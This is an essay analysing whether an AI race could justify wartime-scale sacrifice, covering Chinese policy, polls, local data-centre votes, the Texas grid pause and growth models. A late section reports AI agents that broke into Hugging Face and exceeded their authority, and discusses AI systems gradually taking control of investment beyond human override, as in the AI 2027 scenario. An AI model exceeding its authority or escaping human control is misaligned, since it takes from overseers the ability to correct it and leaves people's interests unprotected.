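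The Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, supports both sides. Many researchers noticed its confident tone. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) that five years earlier policymakers had mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States. But the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that the plan prioritizes widespread use of AI over an exclusive focus on the most advanced systems. The plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), apparently for the first time in a major national policy document, but promises only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that officials may doubt that present methods are the only route to AGI, or may not want to base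 national strategy on a disputed concept.

The sceptics have the stronger case so far. Beijing has set targets for how many people use AI agents, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others. Beijing is urgently trying to make its own chips, but it would have reason to do so even if AI stopped improving, because Washington can cut off its supply.

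Low spending is weaker evidence that China is not racing than it looks, though, because China cannot buy the chips that an all-out race would require. A government determined to win might therefore spend about as much in 2026 as one that was merely interested. China could also be hiding military projects. Beijing's intentions should become clearer as Chinese factories produce more chips. Alibaba plans to start selling its next AI chip in early 2027. If the state then borrows heavily to buy every advanced chip that Chinese factories can make and gives them to a few laboratories, the case that Beijing is racing will be much stronger.

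## What the public would give up for an AI race

If AI spending rose from 2 to 40 percent of American GDP, output did not grow and households bore the whole cost, the average American's consumption would fall from about $66,000 a year to $29,000. That is an upper limit on the cut, because a real build-out would also draw money from other investment and from foreign lenders. The earlier estimate for a 40 percent share was a cut of only a third because it included those sources.

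| If AI's share of GDP rose to... | Yearly loss per American | Fall in American consumption | Fall in Chinese consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $7,700 | 12 percent | 23 percent |
| 20 percent | $17,400 | 26 percent | 49 percent |
| 40 percent | $36,800 | 56 percent | 100 percent |

The American figures are based on a GDP of $33.1 trillion, a population of 342 million and household consumption at 68 percent of GDP. The Chinese figures start from AI spending at 1 percent of GDP and household consumption at 39 percent.

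A 12 percent cut would be smaller than the fall of about 16 percent in wartime Britain. At today's prices, $29,000 is roughly what the average American consumed in the mid-1980s. Americans were not destitute then, but families have since taken on rents and mortgages to match higher incomes. Housing is about a sixth of consumption, and existing houses can't be turned into data centres, so to reach 40 percent, Americans would have to give up about two-thirds of everything else they consume.

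### Why people accept sacrifice in war

Governments can punish people who dodge taxes or military service, but they can't punish everyone at once. In *The Contingencies of Consent* (1997), the political scientist Margaret Levi argues that citizens are more likely to comply willingly if they think the government is treating them fairly and other citizens are doing their part. When people discover that others are not contributing, even those who were willing to comply become less willing.

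*Trustworthy Government* (Levi, 2022) reports that in Canada during the two world wars, English speakers volunteered in large numbers and French speakers hardly at all. Many French speakers thought the government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they feared receiving orders in a language not all of them understood. Both groups faced the same enemy, so the threat alone cannot explain the difference. But we can't attribute all of it to trust in the government, because English speakers probably also felt more attached to Britain.

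Rationing helped people see that their neighbours were also going without, and governments promised to repay those who bought war bonds. Taxes on the rich may have helped too. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that mass warfare led people to demand higher taxes on the wealthy, to share the burden more fairly. Hemel reviews their later book in *Taxation as Compensation*. In advanced economies that mobilized for the First World War, the top income tax rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920, compared with a rise from 10 to 17 percent in those that did not mobilize.

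Hemel accepts this pattern but doubts the explanation. If young men risk their lives, fairness might require everybody at home to pay more, not just the rich. The American top rate also stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 percent as more troops left for Vietnam. He suggests that bargaining power may matter more than arguments about fairness, because armies needed millions of young men and poor and middle-class families could supply them. Dorr and Shin (2020) also stress power in *War, inequality, and taxation*, finding that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the resources to prevent it. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, adds that comparing tax rates between countries cannot isolate the cause of the increases.

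If the bargaining explanation is right, an AI race is less likely to bring a similar deal, because AI companies need chips, land and electricity but not millions of recruits.

### What an AI race could offer in return

An AI race could meet Levi's first condition if most people believed that a rival endangered them and that their own government was acting in good faith. The second would be harder to meet because the early gains go to shareholders, and the richest tenth of American households own most of the shares. Everyone else might be asked to pay higher bills for systems that could take their jobs.

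In *World War AI*, the investor Hunt (2025) thinks AI's supporters will need a war story, with China as the enemy, to justify the public's sacrifices. He points out that the Second World War at least created jobs, and predicts that the AI build-out will create no net jobs. He overstates how similar the two are in scale, since the $4–5 trillion he expects Americans to spend on AI over four years is about 15 percent of one year's GDP, or roughly 4 percent a year. His prediction about jobs may also be wrong, because electricians are in demand now and cheaper services could create other work later. But workers who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to wait for that other work to appear.

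A government could try to make the bargain fairer by taxing AI profits heavily. In Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve says we should not expect very high top tax rates to return, because drones and professional soldiers have made mass armies less likely. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, another review of the book, says people may still support moderate tax increases if they think the state has given somebody an unfair advantage. AI companies have received tax relief and access to federal land, so their critics could argue that the state has favored them unfairly.

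Heavy taxes on AI profits would also weaken the race, since companies are spending in the hope of huge profits. In the 1940s the government bought the weapons itself, so it could tax manufacturers' profits and still get the production it wanted. In a commercial race, it would be hard to promise the public most of the profits and still attract investors.

### How much people say they would pay

Many Americans would probably say yes if a pollster asked whether their country should beat China at AI, because they wouldn't have to give anything up by saying so. Questions that include a price are more useful. In a POLITICO poll reported in *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026), the polling company Public First asked 2,093 American adults about higher electricity bills. The online survey ran from 16 to 19 January 2026. Support for a local data centre halved if it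 added $10 a month to bills. At $25 a month, 39 percent of people who had been open to a local project still supported it, and 48 percent opposed it. At $50, opposition reached almost 60 percent.

The extra $25 a month in the poll is $300 a year. If AI took 10 percent of GDP and households bore the whole cost, a household of 2.5 people would lose about $19,000 a year, more than 60 times as much. The poll suggests that support in ordinary times is shallow, but it doesn't show how much people would accept in an emergency, because they might pay more to protect their country than to have a data centre nearby.

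In the same poll, half of respondents backed building more data centres in the United States. Support among Kamala Harris's voters fell from 49 to 28 percent when the question described the data centres as part of a push by President Trump to develop AI models. The second wording added both Trump and AI, so it is unclear which lowered support. Either way, a president who appealed for sacrifice would start with much less support from the other party.

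More recent polls show stronger opposition to living near a data centre. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) report the organisations' own surveys, and NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports one conducted for Heatmap Pro.

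| Source | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plautz and Marshall | 16–19 January | 2,093 adults | A new data centre within three miles of home | 37% support, 28% oppose |
| Gallup | 2–18 March | US adults | AI data centres in the local area | 27% favour, 71% oppose |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | A data centre near home | 61% oppose |
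| NationofChange | 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters | A new data centre near where they live | About 75% oppose |

Some of the gap between January and March comes from the polls' wording. In the POLITICO poll, 36 percent neither supported nor opposed a local data centre, while almost everyone in Gallup's survey took a side. Gallup's question also mentioned AI. But opinion has also moved. Annenberg found that opposition rose 12 points in four months. In Gallup's survey, more people opposed a local AI data centre than a local nuclear power plant, which 53 percent opposed.

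Polls on slowing AI are less direct. Annenberg found that 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, unchanged since the spring. In a Morning Consult poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 45 percent chose to stop building data centres to reduce electricity demand, and 38 percent chose to keep building them and increase the electricity supply. Someone worried about electricity bills could choose to stop construction and still want AI to advance quickly.

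### Local refusals and the Texas pause

Votes are better evidence than polls because they have consequences. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that favoured them. Seventeen of the 27 banned all or some data centres, three imposed six-month pauses, and others set conditions. Perry, Ohio, for example, now requires developers who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees.

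*From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot* (Javaid, 2026) describes Harwood, North Dakota, as the only place that approved data centres, but voters there only rejected a review requirement. The result across the 41 contests is still strikingly one-sided, though they are not a fair sample of the country because towns usually hold such votes when residents are already angry about a project.

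Governors have responded too. In July, New York's Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for a year for data centres using more than 50 megawatts. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reports that she had already told regulators to plan for data centres to pay more for electricity or supply their own. She gave up little, because the biggest data centres had mostly gone elsewhere. The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow* notes that Trump had warned states that regulating AI would cede ground to China. It also reports that Maine's governor vetoed a similar pause because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill.

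Texas had far more to lose. On 3 August 2026, less than a year after calling the state the epicentre of AI, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the main Texas grid and paused approvals until the audit was finished. According to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026), large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centres accounted for about 90 percent of the requested power.

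The pause stopped less than these figures suggest, partly because many of the requests were speculative. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, put only 66 gigawatts in its top tier in September and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) reports that about 50 counties lie outside ERCOT's region and that the order may also not cover data centres that generate all their own power. Companies could therefore respond by building gas plants on site, which nearby residents might dislike even more.

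Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres in September, but regulators were issuing them again by 16 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. The grid pause still seemed to be in force on 28 November, with ERCOT's findings due on 10 December.

Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Many voters were probably punishing Republicans for other reasons, since Democrats also gained at least 262 state legislative seats across the country. But neither candidate promised faster approvals, even in the country's fastest-growing data-centre market.

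### Do private investors need anyone's consent?

Supporters of the build-out can reply that public consent isn't needed when private investors are paying, because a shareholder who puts her savings into data centres doesn't force her neighbour to contribute. That is mostly right at the present spending level of 2 percent of GDP, but other people already bear some of the cost.

Higher prices are the clearest example. Data centres have helped push up the cost of memory chips and, in some regions, of reserve power. Their effect on household electricity bills is smaller than many people think. A consultant interviewed by Plautz and Marshall found that data centres had not yet raised electricity prices nationally, though he linked them to higher prices in the PJM region. Regulators can also shift costs back to the companies. A proposed standard contract in Texas would make large users pay the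 full cost of the facilities that connect them to the grid.

These protections may not be enough to win people over. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports polling that suggests many Americans care more about what a data centre would do to their community than about their electricity bills.

The evidence on interest rates is weaker. Hunt cites a 2025 New York Fed survey in which lenders rejected credit applications at the highest rate in about 12 years of data, and he blames AI for absorbing the money. But rejection rates don't show where the money went.

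Taxpayers also contribute through tax breaks. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections as ERCOT Queue Tops 1,800* reports that Texas could lose up to $3.2 billion in sales tax over two years, or about $50 per resident a year. The state loses that revenue only to the extent that companies would have built there without the tax breaks.

The reply fails at a much larger scale. If companies raised AI spending to 10 percent of GDP and the whole increase came out of household consumption, prices and interest rates would have to rise until households bought about $2.6 trillion less a year. Nobody would have voted for the cut, and it would fall hardest on people who owned no AI shares. They could still vote for politicians who promised to tax the companies or refuse them permits. Investors can fund a data centre without public consent, but it also needs land and usually a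 grid connection, and elected officials have a say over both.

### China, where households have no vote

Chinese households already give up a great deal of consumption. If they consumed the same share of GDP as households in the average OECD country, they would have another 20 percent of GDP to spend each year. Americans would give up slightly less than that if AI spending rose to 20 percent of GDP and they bore the whole cost. The comparison somewhat overstates what Chinese households give up, because they own much of what they save and some of them save by choice. But they did not vote on the policies that help keep their consumption down.

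The Chinese government has less room to cut household consumption than one might expect from its political system, because households already consume so little. Officials would have to take most of the money for a 40 percent share from other investment.

They also need some cooperation. Levi argues that any kind of government benefits from willing compliance, even when the law requires people to obey. In late 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the strict Covid rules, and within weeks the government had dropped most of the rules. The protests may only have hastened the decision, since the rules were also damaging the economy and failing to contain the virus. Chinese households put up with a small share of GDP for decades, but their consumption was rising quickly, which would not be the case in an AI race that made them poorer.

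## If AI systems directed investment

In every mobilization described so far, people chose the goal and set the budget, and other people could resist paying. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over part of this work. They may mean that AI will advise leaders, manage budgets within limits people set, or control resources itself. Each would affect spending differently.

An AI adviser can affect investment only by persuading the people who make the decisions. A finance chief might ask an AI system how many data centres to build, read a convincing case for more and sign the order. The system could just as well recommend caution. Rival companies that consult similar systems about the same market may also all expand in the same quarter because of the advice they receive.

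If AI systems managed budgets, spending would mainly become faster and better coordinated. A board might approve $100 billion and a ceiling on debt, then let AI systems choose sites, negotiate with suppliers and reschedule deliveries. In 1941, American defence spending lagged far behind the sums committed while people designed weapons, wrote contracts and built plants. AI systems might design and write contracts in days, but they could spend only what the board had approved.

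AI systems would change the goal of investment only if they controlled it. A human government has to leave its people enough to live on, and usually enough to keep them fairly content. An AI system that owned companies, or that nobody could overrule, might pursue a goal that left people much less.

As of 2026, there is little evidence that AI is close to managing large budgets, let alone controlling them. Binder writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But he compares Anthropic's Claude running a small store to "a child running a lemonade stand", and his attempts to automate his own job failed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July exceeded their authority, but they took over computers rather than money or factories.

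People could also lose control gradually while keeping their titles. AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a scenario with one ending in which the AI race continues. By 2029 in that ending, people only pretend to do their jobs, with "leaders still leading, managers still managing", according to a passage copied into notes on the code-sharing site Tangled. Outsiders might find it hard to tell such a government from one still in charge.

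### Machines that build machines

In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments open special economic zones, where AI systems can direct the building of robot factories without the usual red tape. Human leaders authorise the zones because they fear falling behind. Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes on the scenario, gives a projected output of a million robots a month by mid-2028, including specialised factory equipment. The robot economy doubles in about a year at first, then faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, before the scenario came out.

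Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to direct human workers before it replaces them. Workers would wear phones or other sensors so that AI systems could watch them and give each one instructions. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double each worker's output and that better-run firms could triple output again. Moving office workers into manual jobs might double total output once more, for a combined gain of about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots. Much later, microscopic machines might build things faster still.

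To estimate how fast robots could multiply, they compare the output of American factories with the equipment used to produce it. Each year, manufacturing adds value equal to about half the value of its physical capital, so a sector that made only its own equipment would double in about two years. Better management and running factories around the clock might cut this to one year. They admit that the method is rough, partly because factories also need mines and power stations. They say that people may choose to stop at any stage, but they expect military rivalry and the hope of wealth to keep countries going.

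Binder includes the mines and power stations. He uses 2017 input–output tables for 402 American industries, which record what each industry buys from every other. Suppose a fully automated economy has equipment worth 100 and produces 170 a year, of which 70 replaces materials and worn-out parts. If it turns the other 100 into new equipment, its equipment doubles in a year, roughly the rate he finds. If people consume half of that 100, equipment grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 20 months. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, largely because extra factories would have no workers to run them.

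By his estimate, even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth, because they make up a small part of total output. Allowing for construction time, the economy would still double in well under two years. He thinks reinvesting half is a cautious assumption, because companies and countries would have to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. If he is right about the growth rate, the yearly doubling in AI 2027 would leave people very little to consume unless technology improves.

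These rates apply to an economy that already has its robots and automated factories. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, and the first doubling of electricity supply to take about four. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, examine the early years in more detail, assuming human managers are still in charge. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, they think yearly output could clearly reach 1.5–3 million by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. The main constraints are factories and precision gears. Existing gear makers could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they sold to nobody else.

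A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible even two and a half years later. The scenario counts other machines as well as humanoids, and superhuman engineers might find ways around the shortage of gears. But in the historical cases Denain and Rivière find most comparable, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by only 1.4 to 2.2. For example, the yearly growth of American fighter output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold during the Second World War.

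The early robot boom would also be cheap. At $30,000 each, the price Binder uses in an example, ten million robots would cost $300 billion, which is 0.9 percent of American GDP and less than half of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. A shortage of gears would therefore stop the boom long before spending reached a wartime share of GDP, unless companies also began rebuilding much of the supply chain, including power stations, chip plants and mines.

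### How growth changes the sacrifice

Fast growth would make a wartime share much easier to bear. Suppose that consumption, including public services, falls from 80 to 40 percent of output. Consumption halves at once, and it returns to its old level when output has doubled. If output grows at a rate g, this takes

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years. The table also shows how long people would wait to catch up with the consumption they would have had at 3 percent growth without the cut, and to make up everything they had lost in the meantime.

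| Growth after the cut | Back to the old level | Level with the path they gave up | Total loss made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 23 years | Never | Never |
| 20 percent a year | 4 years | 4.5 years | 8 years |
| 100 percent a year | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |

At 3 percent growth, someone who accepted the cut at age 45 would not regain their earlier standard of living until age 68. If growth were 100 percent, the whole period of reduced living standards would be shorter than the American war effort.

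The table assumes that fast growth begins on the day of the cut, but in Binder's account the first doubling takes several years, and households would be waiting during that time. He also expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. A government would have to ask for the sacrifice before anyone knew which row of the table applied.

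### Why people who expect riches save less

Expecting fast growth also gives people a reason to refuse the sacrifice. If you will be ten times richer in a decade, you have little reason to go without now. Economists describe this choice with the equation

consumption growth = (r − ρ)/θ

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, and ρ measures impatience, or how much less people value consumption merely because it comes later. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. A high θ means that they strongly prefer steady consumption to a small amount now and a fortune later. Writing g for consumption growth and solving for the interest rate gives

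r = ρ + θg

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses a ρ of 1 percent and a θ of 1. If people expect consumption to grow by 1 percent a year, the interest rate is 2 percent. If they expect 30 percent, it is 31 percent, because lenders will not postpone consumption for less. With a θ of 2, the same expected growth would give a rate of 61 percent. Expecting a catastrophe also raises the rate, because people who may not live to spend their savings want to spend them now.

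Interest rates like these would be a serious problem for anyone building data centres before the boom arrived. Every $100 of servers that last six years has to bring in about $23 a year after running costs if investors want a 10 percent annual return, and about $39 if they want 31 percent. The hyperscalers already need outside money at today's rates, so widespread belief in an industrial explosion could make the explosion harder to finance.

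The effect changes once machines can actually reproduce themselves, because saving then earns an enormous return. Suppose that every dollar of machines yields R dollars a year after wear, and that people reinvest a share s of this. The stock of machines grows at the rate sR. In steady growth, consumption grows at the same rate and the interest rate equals R, so

sR = (R − ρ)/θ, which gives s = (R − ρ)/(θR)

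If R is 70 percent, about enough to double the stock in a year, and ρ is 1 percent, people reinvest 99 percent of net output when θ is 1, 49 percent when it is 2 and 25 percent when it is 4. The 99 percent figure is plainly unrealistic because it would leave too little for necessities such as food. People reinvest more than 40 percent whenever θ is below about 2.5. The usual range that Chow and colleagues cite corresponds to a θ between 0.5 and 5, so the theory is consistent with either a wartime share or a much smaller one.

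The link between growth and interest rates has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that AI might bring goods so new and desirable that an extra dollar would stay valuable even to the very rich. People might also care mainly about how much they have compared with their neighbours, in which case general abundance would give them no reason to save less. And if growth is very uncertain, some people will save in case they lose out.

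Bond markets have shown no sign of expecting explosive growth, though low yields may be a poor guide. A study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) found that long-term American yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, the return on safe lending falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. Companies would benefit little from cheap safe debt if their shareholders wanted returns of over 20 percent.

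Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had earlier found a reason people might save more despite expecting to be richer. In that model, AI takes over all human labour, and each household receives a share of the AI labour proportional to its wealth at that time. Households therefore save to get ahead of one another, but because they all do so, their relative positions stay the same and they all consume less in the meantime. One-year interest rates reach 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. Lenders want these higher rates because owning capital, such as machines and buildings, gives a household a claim on the AI labour, while lending does not.

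This commercial race among households could raise investment without a government ordering it. However, the model fixes the total amount of AI labour, so one household can gain only if another loses. In Binder's economy, factories can always make more robots, so being rich on a particular day would matter less. Most households also don't follow AI forecasts closely enough to take part, as Maresca acknowledges.

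Conventional growth models imply a much smaller effort. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, calculate that a planner who cared about everyone's long-run welfare would invest about 2 to 13 percent of output in AI, depending on the year, climate policy and how powerful AI turns out to be. Even in their most optimistic case, AI raises yearly growth per person to only about 4 percent by 2100. Their result differs so much from Binder's because AI in their model is a better technology for an economy that still needs people, whereas in his the economy can manufacture its own workers.

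### Owners who hardly consume

The saving equation describes a typical household, which may not be the one deciding how much to invest. Suppose output is 100 and people consume 80. Automation then doubles output to 200, and the owners of the machines receive 60 percent of the income, or 120. Everyone else receives the remaining 80 and spends all of it, so they consume as much as people did before. If the owners reinvest nine-tenths of their income, investment comes to 108, or 54 percent of output. That exceeds the American wartime share without anyone consuming less.

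Much depends, though, on whether the owners' share rises before output does. If it rises to 60 percent while output is still 100, everyone else's consumption falls from 80 to 40. Automation could easily start this way, with companies replacing office workers years before they can build robots in large numbers. Falling wages would then cut consumption as taxes and rationing did in the 1940s, but without a vote or any war bonds to repay.

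The owners might be a few investors, a state or AI systems. Astral Codex Ten says that if AI in the AI 2027 scenario does what people want, power by default ends up with a few dozen technology owners and senior American officials. A billionaire who already owns several houses can save most of any new income. A state in an arms race would have reason to reinvest even more. An AI system needs chips and electricity but no food or holidays, so one that controlled its own income could reinvest nearly all of it, and human impatience (ρ in the equation) would no longer limit investment.

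But saving does not automatically lead to new factories. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes how demand could collapse if income moved from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners who already have most of what they want. Factories would lose customers, and the economy could shrink. This objection is strong if the owners build only to sell to households, but weaker if they want the machines themselves, as a state wants weapons. An AI economy whose goal was to build more of itself would not need household customers.

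### Consent and idle factories

According to one objection, AI cannot create the idle workers and plants that supplied the American war effort, or the attack that persuaded the public to pay for it. Even an AI system that allocated steel perfectly would be limited by how much steel exists. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says sceptics expect the change to take decades because of limits on AI progress, slow factory construction and regulation.

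The objection is partly right about factories. Binder expects idle and underused plants to increase production once machinery becomes more profitable to make, but the United States has much less slack now than in 1940. AI would have to make up the difference by raising the output of people already at work. A gain far smaller than the tenfold one Davidson and Hadshar suggest would be enough. If output rose from 100 to 167 and all of the increase went to one goal, that goal would take 40 percent of output without reducing anything else. American output grew by slightly more than 67 percent between 1939 and 1944.

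The tenfold figure looks too high. The best firms often have better machines as well as better managers, and advice can't help a worker put ten times as much steel through the same furnace. Workers may also resist being watched and corrected by AI all day. Still, a gain of two-thirds over several years is conceivable if AI becomes as capable as Davidson and Hadshar assume. That gain would contribute roughly as much to an AI race as unemployed workers and idle plants contributed to wartime production in the United States.

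Consent is harder to replace. AI might help leaders argue for a sacrifice, but better arguments wouldn't make the terms fairer. Binder raises the possibility that consent will stop mattering. Governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If machines supplied both the revenue and the army, a government could ignore its people, as some oil-rich governments do now.

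That can only happen after automation has gone a long way. Consent therefore matters most at the start, when the government still needs construction workers, taxes and permits, and households face the largest cut relative to what they have. Competition between places does not guarantee that consent. Binder argues that some place will always agree, because if one American state refuses the robots, the factories move next door, and if one country refuses, its rivals get richer. Businesses do move, but Texas paused its grid approvals in 2026 despite having the most to lose.

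### Would authoritarian states have the advantage?

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers whether authoritarian countries might lose the race to build the most capable AI but still win the industrial race that follows. China is the obvious candidate because it already invests heavily and local voters cannot block a factory. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes as little as 6–9 months to build there, compared with two years or more in most Western countries.

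Small delays become important when output doubles every year. If China started producing after 9 months and the United States after 24, and both then doubled yearly from the same starting size, China would have about 2.4 times as much capacity at any later date. But American companies could reduce the gap by converting existing car plants, which takes 6–10 months. They also have far better access to the advanced chips needed for the AI that would run robot factories.

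The wartime record gives only modest support to the idea that authoritarian states mobilize better, because centralized planning did not explain how heavily countries mobilized. AI that tracked every factory and power line might help China's planners stop cities from duplicating one another's projects. But a reader of Forethought's page points out that an AI planner could work out what a chair costs to make, yet would find it much harder to know, without prices, how much each person wants one.

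That weakness matters less when most output consists of machines for making machines, because engineers can state exactly what a robot factory needs. An authoritarian government would therefore have its clearest advantage in the early years, when it could hold down consumption and clear land by decree. Once machines supplied most of the labour and nearly all of the growth, a democracy could devote a huge share of output to building more machines without cutting household consumption, if the machines' owners, or the voters who taxed those owners, chose to do so.
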